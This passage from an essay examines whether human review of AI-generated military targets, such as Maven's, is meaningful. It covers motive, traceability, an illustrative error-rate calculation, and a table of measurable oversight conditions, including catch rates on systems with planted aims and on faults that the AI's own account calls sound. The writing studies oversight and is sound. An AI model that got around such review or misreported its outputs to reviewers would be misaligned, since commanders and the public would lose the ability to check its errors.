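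Motive is harder to assess from outside. Feldstein says militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. A reviewer in such an organisation slows the output that commanders are trying to increase. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says militaries seldom ask for tools that would help prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

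Tracing is also difficult. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei may have lacked access to the classified details, and military commanders may know much more. But tracing requires at least one person who understood the system and was in a position to take responsibility, and the public does not yet know whether there was one.

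People would not necessarily have done better without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. Lewis says that civilian casualties have often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

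Such checks matter more at this scale. If 1% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, three wrong targets remain on the list after one day. By the end of the first month, 13,000 targets had been struck. At the same rates, about 39 wrong targets would get past review for 13,000 proposed. These rates are invented, but no real ones are public, and without them nobody outside the military can tell whether human review made the strikes much safer.

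Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that after grave civilian harm, the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and publicly account for what happened. No rule requires this. In March, the month the investigation began, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status. Under an approach like Green's, the military would first have had to show that people could oversee the system at its intended pace of use.

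### Conditions an organisation can measure

The accounts and legal tests can be combined into six conditions. Meeting one does not make up for missing another. An analyst, for example, needs both a current image and authority. An organisation can measure a sign of each condition, although reviewers who know what is measured may work to satisfy the measure rather than the condition. The organisation should repeat the measurements because skill fades and approval becomes routine.

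Most people who review single outputs can judge whether an output is correct and sometimes whether it fits the intent. Judging the system's aim usually requires investigators with access to the system itself, so they are the ones who need to meet the conditions for meaningful oversight on that question.

| Condition | A measurable sign | Which question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on cases that independent experts have already settled | Correctness; fit to intent, if the principal has settled the cases; aim, if the cases are systems with known planted aims |
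| Time | Time spent on each case, compared with how long a full check takes | All three, though an aim takes far longer to investigate |
| Information | Share of cases in which the reviewer consults a source the AI system did not supply | Correctness, through outside records; fit to intent, through the principal's own words; aim, through tests and access to the system |
| Authority | Share of the reviewer's stops that take effect in time | All three |
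| Motive | Extra minutes, forms and permissions it takes to reject an output instead of accepting it | All three |
| Independence | Catch rate on planted faults that the AI system's own account describes as sound | Correctness; fit to intent, if the principal recorded their wishes beforehand; aim, if the evidence does not come from the system's account of itself |
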